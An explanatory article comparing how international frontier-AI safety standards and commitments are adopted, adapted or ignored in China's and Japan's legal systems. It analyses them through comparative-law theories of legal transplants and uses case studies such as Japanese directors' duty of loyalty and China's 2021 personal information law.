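# International frontier-AI safety standards in the legal systems of China and Japan

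## International AI safety standards and the rule-making systems of China and Japan

International AI safety standards are published rules, codes and test methods meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Since 2023, standards bodies, groups of governments, AI companies and legislatures have written them. Several have reached China and Japan, where ministries, standards committees and companies copied some passages, rewrote others and did not use the rest. Comparative lawyers call a rule or institution that moves from one legal system to another a legal transplant, and have long disagreed about why some transplants stay intact and others change.

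Chinese regulators examine generative AI services before the public can use them, while Japanese ministries have relied on guidelines that carry no penalties. Both approaches are changing. China issued version 3.0 of its AI safety framework in September 2026, and Japan outlined binding duties with penalties in November 2026.

### What counts as frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems that developers build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting text, generating images and writing code. The best-known definition comes from the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The policy database AGORA reproduces the text in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul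 Summit 2024* (2024).

That definition changes as the technology advances, which makes it hard to enforce. Legislators have therefore mostly relied on a measure they can check, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The European Union applies its strictest duties from 10²⁵ and basic ones from 10²³. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI texts, cites estimates from May 2026 that put three models above the three states' threshold and about fifteen more between it and the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

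Computing power is only a proxy for capability, so a capable model trained with little of it can fall below a compute threshold. This became a practical concern in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its low-cost model R1. New York's legislators then added to their bill a lower threshold for models distilled from larger ones, probably with DeepSeek in mind, according to CSIS, but later removed it. The EU's AI Office can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's threshold.

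### The international instruments

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI, on 18 December 2023 (IEC 2023). An organisation that follows it sets policies for its use of AI, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, checks the results and corrects its procedures in a repeating cycle. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts this approach with examining particular AI applications. Both a bank with a chatbot and a frontier developer can use the standard, and it contains no test for identifying dangerous models. Compliance is voluntary, though companies can hire outside auditors to certify it.

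The G7 published the Hiroshima code of conduct on 30 October 2023, during Japan's presidency of the group. The official wording, in the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, offers "voluntary guidance" to developers of the most advanced systems and leaves them to apply it in proportion to risk.

**Company commitments.** Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese developer among them, and none was Japanese. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that identifies dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and specifies how the company will respond when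 a model reaches one. In the extreme case, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model. The commitments are voluntary, and signatories may change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

**European law.** The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. All providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intrusion. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, according to its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is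 higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Providers may also sign up to a separate Code of Practice, which sets out detailed measures for meeting the duties.

**American state law.** California's frontier AI law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Illinois law's first duties begin in January 2027 and its main ones in 2028. All three laws require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Only Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier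 AI* (2026). As of 29 November 2026, Congress had not passed a statute to override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Government institutes that test AI models formed an international network in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members, which include Japan but not China. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance on how outside evaluators should choose tests, run them and report the results. The network cannot compel developers or governments to use this guidance.

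Only the European duties and the three state laws carry penalties, and none of them is law in China or Japan. They can still apply to a Chinese or Japanese developer that does business abroad. The Illinois statute covers anyone who develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly within the state, and the EU's duties apply to a model placed on the European market wherever its provider is based.

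The line between voluntary commitments and law has also become less sharp than this sorting suggests. All nine texts that CSIS compared include a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. California law now requires, in outline, what companies promised in Seoul in 2024. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into legal requirements. A Chinese or Japanese drafter who wants a rule on safety frameworks can therefore find much the same content in a company pledge, an annex to a regulation or a statute, and has to choose how binding to make it at home.

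### How a rule acquires force in China

In China's hierarchy of legal sources, statutes rank directly below the constitution. The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations that add detail to the statutes. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which must be consistent with both. Most of China's binding rules on AI so far are departmental rules issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services and generative AI, often jointly with other ministries.

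Under the Legislation Law, a departmental rule may not add duties for companies or citizens without a basis in a statute or an act of the State Council. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, the only sanctions it can create by itself are warnings, public criticism and capped fines. The CAC's interim measures on generative AI, issued with six other agencies in 2023, accordingly name the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law among their parent statutes and refer to such laws for most penalties. Departmental rules are attractive because agencies can issue them quickly. The CAC published a draft of the measures in April 2023 and the final text in July, and a statute could hardly pass that fast. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, so the officials who write and apply its rules answer to the Party leadership as well as to the state.

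Technical standards form a separate ladder. The Standardization Law, in its 2017 revision, divides national standards into two grades:

- GB standards are mandatory. The law reserves them for health and safety, national security, ecological security and the basic needs of economic and social management. Nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that falls short of one.
- GB/T standards are recommended. The state encourages companies to use them, and a company that ignores one breaks no law by that fact alone.

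China's national technical committee on cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, drafts most of the country's AI safety standards. Its members include officials, companies and research institutes. Besides drafting national standards (GB and GB/T), TC260 publishes its own technical documents, which appear sooner because they do not need the same approvals. These documents can serve as trial runs for national standards. For example, TC260 published a technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024, and a GB/T standard took over the subject in 2025.

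GB/T standards and TC260 documents are formally voluntary, but a regulator can make them binding in practice without changing that status. The process starts with a binding rule in general terms, for example that a provider must assess the security of a service before launch. A recommended standard then specifies how many questions to put to the model and what share of bad answers is too many. Officials review the provider's assessment against the standard, as they do in the filing procedure for generative AI services. Companies will therefore follow the standard, because departing from it risks a refusal or a long delay.

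Other governments reach a similar result more openly. Chin, Raho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* that a legislature can turn a voluntary standard into a legal requirement by citing it in a law. In China, a voluntary standard can have a similar effect without that citation. The letter T, which marks a Chinese standard as voluntary, is therefore weak evidence of how much the standard matters. Anyone tracing a foreign standard into China will learn more from whether officials test products against it, and at what point in a product's life.

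### How a rule acquires force in Japan

In Japan, too, statutes are at the top of the scale, and the Diet, the national parliament, enacts them. The Cabinet and the ministries issue orders and ordinances to carry out statutes, but they may not impose duties or restrict rights without statutory authority. A new obligation on AI developers that carries a penalty therefore has to go through the Diet.

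Many Japanese statutes impose no penalties. A "basic law", for example, states aims, assigns responsibilities and requires the government to draw up a plan. The AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed on 28 May 2025, is of this type. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a white paper on Japanese AI policy, notes that the Act creates a headquarters within the government and contains no new regulations or penalties.

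Japanese law also uses the duty to make efforts (*doryoku gimu*), a clause under which a company "must endeavour" to do something. A company that fails to do it is not fined, and courts seldom find a breach because it is hard to prove that a company did not try. The clause does give a ministry a statutory basis for asking a company what it has done. Legislators can also replace the clause with a binding rule later. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act of 1985 required employers to endeavour to treat women equally in recruitment and promotion, and a 1997 revision turned those clauses into prohibitions. A duty on AI developers could become binding in the same way, though nothing guarantees it.

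Guidelines rank below statutes, and the Cabinet Office and the ministries can publish them without going through the Diet because they create no legal duty. They are soft law, meaning that the government expects companies to follow them but attaches no legal penalties. The most important ministries for AI are the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In June 2023 a Cabinet Office council told them to merge their separate guidelines, and the combined AI Guidelines for Business came out in April 2024. According to CSIS, these two ministries hold what AI expertise the government has, and the Cabinet Office depends largely on staff whom they lend it for short periods. The two ministries are therefore likely to shape a Japanese AI text even when another body publishes it.

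Companies in Japan follow non-binding texts partly because of administrative guidance (*gyōsei shidō*), in which a ministry steers particular companies through requests, recommendations and advice instead of orders. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 defines and limits this practice. Guidance must stay within the ministry's field and rely on voluntary cooperation, and officials may not punish a company for declining. The company can ask for the request in writing. If a ministry means to give the same advice to many companies, it must normally settle the common content in advance and publish it, which is one way that general guidelines and private advice from officials support each other.

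The ban on reprisals responds to cases like one that reached the Supreme Court in 1985, in which Tokyo officials withheld a building confirmation while they pressed a developer to settle with the neighbours. The court found the delay unlawful once the developer had made its refusal plain. Companies rarely take a dispute that far. The ministry that gives the advice may also grant licences, award subsidies and draft the next statute, so a company that expects to deal with it for decades has reason to follow the advice.

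CSIS puts more weight on culture, arguing that soft law may work in Japan because most businesses accept such norms as part of relations between government and industry. The paper gives no compliance figures, and it concedes that guidelines often do not reach small and medium-sized companies and that malicious actors disregard them. Soft law also seems likely to be less effective for frontier AI, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters abroad. A Japanese ministry's influence over a domestic manufacturer comes from a long relationship, and its ties to a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou are weaker.

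Technical standards play a modest role in the Japanese system. The competent minister adopts Japanese Industrial Standards (JIS) after a committee of experts and users has deliberated on them, and since a 2018 amendment they can cover data and services as well as goods. They are voluntary, but a standard gains legal force when a statute or ordinance refers to it, and suppliers have a commercial reason to follow it when a public purchaser or large customer asks for it. JIS resemble Chinese GB/T standards in this respect, but Japan has no equivalent of the CAC's filing procedure for generative AI to reinforce them.

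Japan has its own reason to borrow from international texts. According to the same CSIS paper, the government believes it cannot set worldwide standards through market weight, as the United States can, or drive global standardisation, as the EU does, so it works for common principles that make different national systems compatible. On this account, Japan's AI strategy has been more concerned with compatibility than with reducing risks at home. If so, Japanese guidelines are partly meant to match international texts closely, and a faithful copy does not by itself show that officials judged the content necessary for safety.

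### Degrees of adoption and the four outcomes

Standards bodies have a formal vocabulary for copying. Under ISO and IEC rules, which both China and Japan use, a national standard declares one of three degrees of correspondence to an international one:

- **Identical (IDT):** the technical content and structure are the same, apart from translation and small editorial changes. Whatever complies with one text complies with the other.
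- **Modified (MOD):** the national text departs from the international one in substance, but it marks each departure and explains it.
- **Not equivalent (NEQ):** the texts differ without a clear account of the changes, or little of the original remains. ISO and IEC do not count this as adoption.

SIST's *Information technology* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Slovenian standards institute, shows that Slovenia published ISO/IEC 42001 as SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 on 7 May 2026. The prefix "EN" marks a text that came through the European standards bodies, whose members adopt European standards unchanged, so the adoption is identical. If Slovenia had been free to add a marked clause requiring companies to send every risk assessment to a ministry, the result would have been a modified adoption. A domestic standard with a few of the same terms and a general call for risk assessment would have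 been not equivalent.

These labels have two drawbacks for a study of legal transplants. They exist only for technical standards, so no one declares whether a ministry guideline is an identical or a modified version of the Hiroshima code. And they describe wording alone. An identical GB/T standard may be a badge that exporters buy to reassure foreign customers, or it may become the yardstick by which a regulator admits products to the market, and the label would be the same. A broader classification, with four outcomes, covers the cases in China and Japan:

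- **Taken over unchanged.** The receiving country keeps the substance of the text and uses it for the same purpose as at its source. Translation does not count as a change.
- **Text adapted.** The purpose stays the same, but drafters add, remove or rewrite provisions.
- **Function changed.** The rule keeps its wording or form and serves a different purpose in the receiving country, for instance when a voluntary management tool becomes a condition for entering the market.
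- **Not taken up.** The instrument was available and relevant, and the country did without it.

A single instrument can produce more than one of these results. Drafters may rewrite half of a code and also use it for a new purpose, or a company may sign a commitment that its government never turns into a rule. In such cases, each result applies to a particular provision and actor.

The first three outcomes also assume that borrowing took place, but similar wording is weak evidence of that. Illinois did borrow from other states. Latham & Watkins describe its statute as modelled substantially on those of California and New York, with materially identical thresholds. CSIS, however, attributes the similarity between the American state laws and the EU's Code of Practice to the same researchers, companies and civil society groups working on several texts at once. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported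 an early California bill and then chaired a working group for the European code.

The same caution applies even more to China and Japan, whose experts sit on international committees and help write some of the texts that their own countries later adopt. A declared degree of adoption, an official explanation that names the foreign source, or distinctive shared wording can document a transplant. If two governments both ask developers to assess cyber risks, they may have noticed the same danger independently. "Not taken up" is the hardest outcome to establish, because officials rarely publish what they decided to leave out, and a rule missing from one text may appear later in another.

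## Theories of how law moves between countries

Showing that one country borrowed a rule from another does not explain why it did so or why the rule later changed. Comparative lawyers have debated both questions for decades, and economists, sociologists and anthropologists have added their own theories. Most of these writers were writing about contracts, divorce, companies or bankruptcy, not AI. Those subjects are older, so enough time has passed to see how the borrowed rules turned out.

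### Borrowing, social fit and political power

Alan Watson, a Scottish legal historian, argued in his chapter *Legal Transplants* that law in the western world has developed mainly by borrowing, at most times and in most places, because copying saves lawmakers the slow work of thinking. They may borrow even when the result serves neither society at large nor the ruling elite. In *Authority of Law; and Law*, he added that lawmakers also want authority for what they enact, so they will take even unsuitable law from the most acceptable donor.

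His best evidence is the long survival of Roman law. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian's compilers in Constantinople assembled the Digest from the writings of jurists who had lived about three hundred or more years earlier. They barely changed the substance and left it in Latin, which most educated people in the empire could not easily read. Even so, Western Europe later used Justinian's compilation as a model. Some Roman rules remained after the reason for them had gone. For example, the Roman contract of mandate covered services that one person agreed to do for another without pay. The French civil code of 1804 kept the contract but let the parties agree on payment, which removed the main reason for treating it separately from hire.

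Richard Abel, an American sociologist of law, objected in 1982 that Watson's account of legal borrowing was not a theory. A long list of borrowings shows that borrowing is common, but it doesn't help predict which rule a country will adopt next or what officials will do with it. Watson's evidence also comes mostly from private law, in which, as he notes, governments have usually taken little interest, whereas they are very interested in AI safety.

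Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer who taught in England, thought that whether a law can move between countries depends mainly on politics. In *On Uses and Misuses of Comparative Law*, Kahn-Freund (1974) placed legal rules on a scale from a carburettor, which a mechanic only has to fit properly into another car, to a kidney, which the recipient's body may reject. Montesquieu had argued in the eighteenth century that one nation's laws seldom suit another, partly because of differences in climate, religion, customs, trade and government. Kahn-Freund thought that industry, mass media and travel had weakened most of these obstacles, while the political ones had grown. The political obstacles he named were the gulf between dictatorships and democracies, the difference between presidential and parliamentary government, and the power of organised interests such as business and trade unions. In his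 view, a rule is hard to transfer when it depends closely on how its home country distributes power.

Kahn-Freund drew his examples from family law, court procedure and labour relations. England had recently taken even details of its divorce reform from Australia and New Zealand, although divorce might be expected to be bound up with religion and custom. Procedure, which helps to settle who holds power, was harder to move. Switzerland had unified almost all its private and criminal law, but each canton kept its own civil procedure. His labour example was Britain's Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which borrowed heavily from American law, for instance by treating agreements between unions and employers as contracts. American agreements were formal documents for a single plant, whereas British ones were often a stage in continuous bargaining that relied on unwritten custom. Kahn-Freund expected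 the British system to reject these provisions, and Parliament repealed the Act within months of the lecture's publication.

He also found that drafters of international texts had allowed for the problem. The International Labour Organization's conventions state the freedom to form unions in strict terms, but for collective bargaining they require only "measures appropriate to national conditions". Countries may also reject international rules on technical subjects. Britain accepted the rules on bills of lading but refused the Geneva conventions of 1930 and 1931 on bills of exchange and cheques, because its legal profession was attached to a successful British statute of 1882.

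Watson replied to Kahn-Freund in *Legal Transplants and Law Reform* (1976) that a reformer can borrow a foreign rule successfully while knowing nothing of its political background, because the reformer wants a usable idea. The two men were partly explaining different things, since Watson's material shows how foreign rules enter the statute book, while Kahn-Freund's is about what happens when people with power at home have reason to resist them.

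### Whether a rule keeps its meaning

Pierre Legrand, who teaches comparative law in Paris, rejects the idea of legal transplants altogether. *A Impossibilidade de “Transplantes Jurídicos”*, the Portuguese edition of an essay he published in English in 1997, argues that no rule fully explains itself, so readers must interpret it using assumptions they acquired through their upbringing and legal training. In Legrand's view, the meaning they arrive at is part of the rule. A legislature that copies a foreign text therefore imports only the words, and local readers give them a new meaning. The result is a different rule with the same wording.

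Watson and Legrand drew opposite lessons from the same anecdote. A former member of the Scottish Law Commission recalled that English and Scottish teams working on a common law of contract thought in opposed ways even where they seemed to share common ground. Watson considered this a worry for academics, because practising lawyers and business people notice little besides differences between rules. Legrand quotes the passage to argue that Watson's idea of a rule is too thin. The anecdote is good evidence that lawyers from neighbouring systems can understand the same text differently, but it does not show that their courts would decide cases differently.

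Watson answered that he had never expected a borrowed rule to work exactly as it did in its country of origin, and that even within one country a rule means different things to different people. He maintained that shared wording still brings two legal systems closer together. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "transplant" means. If a transplanted rule must keep an identical meaning, no transplant has ever happened, and the theory cannot distinguish a close copy from a rule that has changed beyond recognition.

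Gunther Teubner, a German legal sociologist, preferred the term "legal irritant". His example in *Legal Irritants* (1998) was a European directive that had brought the continental principle of good faith into British consumer contracts. English judges had earlier called such a duty "unworkable in practice". Teubner argued that a foreign rule disturbs the system that receives it. Local lawyers have to rebuild the rule in their own terms and then change some of their own rules to accommodate it. He expected English law neither to reject good faith nor to absorb it, the two outcomes commentators were debating. He thought the directive, though meant to unify European law, would produce new differences because the British and continental economies work differently.

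Teubner's position avoids some weaknesses of its rivals. He points out that Legrand has trouble explaining the many quick and successful transfers between western countries, and that Watson pays too little attention to the outside pressures that make lawmakers look abroad. Later developments in English law only partly support Teubner. In 2001 the House of Lords interpreted the directive's good faith requirement as fair and open dealing, and Lord Bingham said the idea was not wholly unfamiliar to British lawyers. English law still has no general duty of good faith in contracts, although since 2013 judges have implied one into some long-term agreements. This is a smaller change than the "fundamental" one Teubner predicted. But his theory doesn't specify when the disturbance should appear, which makes it hard to refute.

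### The transplant effect

In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard tried to measure what difference it makes how a country borrows law. They examined the legal systems of 49 countries and separated those that had developed their formal law largely by themselves from those that had received it from abroad. They called a receiving country receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, and unreceptive if it met neither condition.

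To compare the results, they built an index of "legality" from five ratings: effective courts, the rule of law, absence of corruption, low risk of expropriation, and low risk of broken contracts. They then estimated how the way a country received its law affected legality, and how legality affected national income per head. Unreceptive countries had clearly weaker legality and, as a result, lower incomes. Whether the law came from the English, French, German or Scandinavian family mattered less, and that result depended on how they measured legality. Their explanation is that law works when judges, lawyers and citizens understand it well enough to use it and to demand improvements.

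Japan's experience in the late nineteenth century is an example of active reception. The Diet postponed the 1890 civil code, which owed much to French law, and a Japanese committee rewrote it with close attention to German drafts before it took effect in 1898. The study's sample did not include mainland China. The study also classified countries long after it was clear how their legal systems had fared, so hindsight may have influenced the classification. A finding about whole legal systems also may not hold for a single technical standard.

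### Imitation and market pressure

Organisations also become alike without legislation. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, describes three ways this happens. An organisation may change under pressure from a government or a partner on which it depends (coercive), copy others when it is unsure what to do (mimetic), or hire people whose profession has taught them the same methods (normative). The paper's main example of mimetic change is Japan, which in the late nineteenth century sent officials to study the courts, army and police in France, the navy and postal system in Britain, and banking in the United States.

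The article offered hypotheses for others to test but no measurements of its own. John Meyer and Brian Rowan had already pointed out in 1977 that an organisation can adopt a respected structure for show and carry on working as before. A company may therefore publish a safety policy that closely resembles a foreign competitor's while its own engineers ignore it. Finding out whether they follow the policy takes evidence from inside the company.

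Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, attributes convergence between countries' laws to market size. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she gives five conditions for European rules to spread without a treaty. The market must be large, the regulator must be capable, and the rules must be strict. The regulated product must also be tied to consumers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and companies must find it impractical to make a separate version for each market. Exporters then follow the strictest rules everywhere. Some also lobby their own governments for similar laws, so that their domestic competitors bear the same costs.

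Data protection is her best-known case. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main European data rights to its consumers worldwide. But companies do not always apply European rules everywhere. Meta launched its social network Threads in other markets in July 2023 and did not release it in the EU until December. The spread of AI rules depends heavily on whether companies can vary the product by market. A developer trains a large model once, at great cost, but can change its filters, features and availability by country. European rules on training should therefore spread more readily than rules on how people use the finished service.

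### Intermediaries, repeated bargaining and selective adaptation

Several theories focus on the people who translate, explain and promote foreign rules. Sally Engle Merry, an American anthropologist, studied how local campaigns took up international norms on violence against women, with fieldwork in places including China, Hong Kong, India and Fiji. Her book *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006) calls this process vernacularisation. In Hong Kong, rural women who could not inherit family land first described this as a wrong done by relatives. Activists and politicians helped them present it as sex discrimination, and the legislature changed the inheritance law in 1994.

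Merry found that intermediaries who adapt a norm to a local setting changed how it was presented more than they changed its core. They need to use local terms to win support, but a norm that fits existing beliefs perfectly can't change them. Her cases come from social movements with sympathetic outside funders. Engineers on a standards committee answer to an employer or a ministry, so they may change more of a technical standard's core when they adapt it.

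Terence Halliday and Bruce Carruthers studied bankruptcy law in Indonesia, South Korea and China after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. Their article *The Recursivity of Law* (2007) describes lawmaking as a series of rounds. International bodies write a model, national legislators enact a version, local courts and debtors apply or evade it, and the results lead to another round at home and sometimes to a new model abroad. Four things keep the rounds going: vague wording, contradictions within the law, disagreement about what the problem is, and the exclusion of people who will later have to apply the law. Indonesia, which depended on loans from the International Monetary Fund, enacted reforms quickly, but local resistance weakened them in practice. China faced no such pressure and passed its bankruptcy law in 2006, after more than a decade of drafting.

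The theory implies that a transplant should not be judged by its first version. Its weakness is that almost any later amendment can count as another round. It is most useful where researchers can trace a country's objections into a revised international text.

In *Legal Reform in China* (2004), Pitman Potter, a Canadian specialist in Chinese law, proposed three factors that influence which foreign rules Chinese officials keep. *Perception* is how officials understand the foreign rule and its purpose. *Complementarity* is whether they can combine it with local norms without destroying either. *Legitimacy* is whether the people affected accept the result. Potter applied this account of "selective adaptation" to the trade and business rules China took on when it joined the World Trade Organization. The factors are easier to identify after a decision than before it, and legitimacy is hard to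 observe where people cannot openly oppose a law.

China has recently become a source of law for other countries as well. Erie and Lin (2025), in *The Travels and Travails of Chinese Law in Inter-Asia*, examine Chinese law in Cambodia, Uzbekistan and Vietnam and propose two corrections to the usual account of legal transplants. The first is that people move law, so a study should identify who moved it and why. The second is that receiving states choose among several models, and many already have legal systems built from the laws of different countries. China's own law is also mixed. Its company law has come to resemble American law, and its criminal law borrows from Germany. A Chinese or Japanese drafter of AI rules may be comparing European, American and international texts at once, so looking for a single origin is risky.

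### The duty of loyalty in Japanese company law

In 1950, during the American-led occupation, the Diet revised Japanese company law along American lines. One new clause required directors to perform their duties loyally on behalf of the company. In American law, this duty of loyalty forbids directors from putting their own interests before the company's, and courts treat it separately from the duty of care, which requires diligence. Japan already had a duty of care, taken from German law, and specific rules for directors who competed with their company or did business with it.

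In *Re-examining Legal Transplants* (2003), Hideki Kanda and Curtis Milhaupt found that directors' new duty of loyalty had almost no separate effect in Japan for nearly forty years. The leading case began when a shareholder of Yawata Steel sued over the company's donation of 3.5 million yen to the governing party. Japan's Supreme Court held in 1970 that the loyalty clause merely clarified the existing duty of care. Courts began to apply the clause separately from the duty of care only in the late 1980s, for example against directors who lured employees away to a rival business.

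Kanda and Milhaupt attribute the delay to two kinds of poor fit. Micro-fit, or how well a rule complements the laws around it, was poor because the rule largely overlapped with older provisions. Macro-fit is how well the rule suits the wider economy. In post-war Japan, banks monitored companies, directors were mostly career employees, and hostile takeovers and shareholder suits were rare, so few people had a use for the duty. These conditions weakened from the late 1980s. In 1993 the Diet also fixed the court fee for shareholder suits on a company's behalf at 8,200 yen, whatever the sum at stake, and such suits multiplied.

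Watson's theory explains why a poorly fitting rule survived, though an occupying power chose the donor. DiMaggio and Powell would call the adoption coercive. Kahn-Freund's test explains why the rule went unused for so long, because it depended on active shareholders, whom Japan largely lacked. Legrand can point to the 1970 judgment, in which Japanese judges interpreted an American duty through a German one. The later cases are harder to reconcile with his view, because the clause came to serve some of the functions of its American model without any wholesale change in Japanese legal culture. The disturbance that Teubner's theory predicts is hard to find in the first four decades. Bradford's theory does not apply, since no export market required the change.

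The case also shows how much a verdict depends on its date. A researcher in 1975 would have called the transplant a failure.

### European data protection rules in China's law of 2021

China drew on foreign law when it wrote its Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect on 1 November 2021. The official explanation of the first draft, in October 2020, acknowledged that the drafters had drawn on foreign practice and mentioned rules of the European Union and other international bodies. The law resembles the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in many ways. Both require a legal basis for handling personal data, give people rights to see, correct and delete it, require assessments of risky uses and apply to some companies abroad. The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the Chinese law allows fines of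 up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.

The drafters changed or left out other parts:

- **The regulator.** The GDPR requires independent supervisory authorities. The Chinese law gives the coordinating role to the CAC, which also answers to the Party leadership.
- **Grounds for using data.** European companies may rely on their "legitimate interests" if these outweigh the individual's. The Chinese law has no such general ground.
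- **Data leaving the country.** Operators of critical infrastructure and companies that handle large volumes of personal data must store it in China, and must normally pass a CAC security assessment before sending it abroad.
- **Foreign governments.** Companies need official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police, and the state may retaliate against countries that discriminate against China in this field.

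In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan under the Personal Information Protection Law and two other laws, on cybersecurity and data security. The investigation had begun as a national security review, days after Didi listed its shares in New York. China thus applies rules that in Europe protect individuals, partly against the state, alongside rules on state control of data. The rules still protect individuals in China, since the law restricts what companies may do with customers' information. The change of function affects some provisions much more than others.

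Kahn-Freund's theory fits this case best. China readily adopted rights against companies but not the independent regulator, which would have redistributed power. Potter's account fits almost as well, because the drafters kept what they could combine with existing data-security policy. Bradford's theory can explain why Chinese exporters already knew European rules, but market pressure alone would not have produced the clauses on retaliation. Legrand's argument holds for a phrase such as "personal information rights", which means something different where citizens have little recourse against the state, but it is less convincing for a rule that a company must delete data on request. The case is weaker evidence about the transplant effect, because one statute cannot show whether a receptive country would have enforced the same text better.

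### Culture as an explanation

Scholars and officials often explain Japanese law by national character. In 1963 the legal sociologist Kawashima Takeyoshi attributed Japan's low number of lawsuits to a traditional preference for informal settlement. John Haley, an American scholar of Japanese law, challenged this in *The Myth of the Reluctant Litigant* (1978). He showed that Japanese people brought more civil suits per head in parts of the prewar period than after the Second World War. If modern life had been weakening the traditional preference, the rate should have risen.

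Haley looked to institutions instead. Japan had few judges and lawyers because the state limited the number it trained. Cases took years, and courts had weak powers to enforce their orders. People therefore had practical reasons to settle, whatever they thought of litigation. In *The Unreluctant Litigant?* (2006), Tom Ginsburg and Glenn Hoetker used data from Japan's prefectures to examine a sharp rise in civil suits during the 1990s. They linked the rise to more lawyers, reformed procedure and the economic slump, and found little support for the cultural account. The jump in shareholder suits after the 1993 fee cut also supports the institutional account.

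Culture may still explain why successive Japanese governments kept the legal profession so small. Perhaps voters and officials both disliked litigation and built institutions to match. Haley's evidence does not rule this out, and his *Authority without Power* (1991) gave consensus and community a large part in Japanese governance. But he did show that a habit is weak evidence of a cultural preference when costs and incentives would also produce it.

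Claims that "legal tradition" explains a country's AI policy need to be checked against other explanations. CSIS attributes Japanese soft law to culture, but the ministries' hold over companies could also explain it. In China, a preference for approval before release could reflect an old tradition of state supervision or the powers that recent laws gave the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Changes over time can help to show which explanation is right. If companies' conduct shifts soon after a ministry gains or loses a power, culture is unlikely to be the main cause, because it rarely changes that fast.

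### What the theories predict for AI safety standards

Several theories predict the same outcome for the same standard, so a result that fits one of them supports it only weakly. For each theory, the last column of the table gives a finding that would count against it. Potter wrote about China, and the entry for Japan extends his argument.

| Theory | Prediction for China | Prediction for Japan | Finding that would count against it |
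|---|---|---|---|
| Watson: borrowing needs little social fit | Drafters copy respected foreign texts, including parts that suit China badly | Drafters copy G7 and ISO texts closely, whatever the domestic need | Drafters regularly write rules from scratch although a respected model exists |
| Kahn-Freund: political power decides | Test methods travel; independent checks on the state do not | Rules travel until they threaten ministries or organised industry | A rule that redistributes power arrives intact and works, against the wishes of those who lose by it |
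| Legrand: meaning stays behind | Officials give words such as "safety" a local meaning | Companies and ministries read the same words in a Japanese way | Chinese, Japanese and foreign assessors reach the same decisions on the same facts |
| Teubner: the rule disturbs the system | The borrowed standard changes, and so do the Chinese rules around it | A borrowed code alters existing guidelines or statutes and changes with them | The standard is in active use for years, and neither it nor the rules around it change |
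| Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard: reception matters | Adapted or familiar standards work better than literal copies | The same, with an advantage for texts that Japanese experts helped to write | Unfamiliar standards work equally well without adaptation |
| DiMaggio and Powell: organisations copy one another | Companies and standards bodies imitate foreign leaders where risks are unclear | Ministries and companies copy the practice of close partners | Organisations with the closest foreign ties differ most from their partners |
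| Bradford: market power | Exporters apply EU rules at home when separate versions cost too much | The same, followed by industry pressure for similar Japanese rules | Companies that need the EU market and cannot split their products still keep to other rules elsewhere |
| Merry: local translation | Experts present foreign ideas in the language of Chinese policy and keep the core | Experts tie foreign ideas to familiar business practice and keep the core | A standard takes hold without intermediaries, or loses its core in their hands |
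| Halliday and Carruthers: repeated bargaining | China revises its version and presses for changes to the international text | Japan revises its rules as it helps to revise international ones | One round settles the matter, and experience at home changes nothing abroad |
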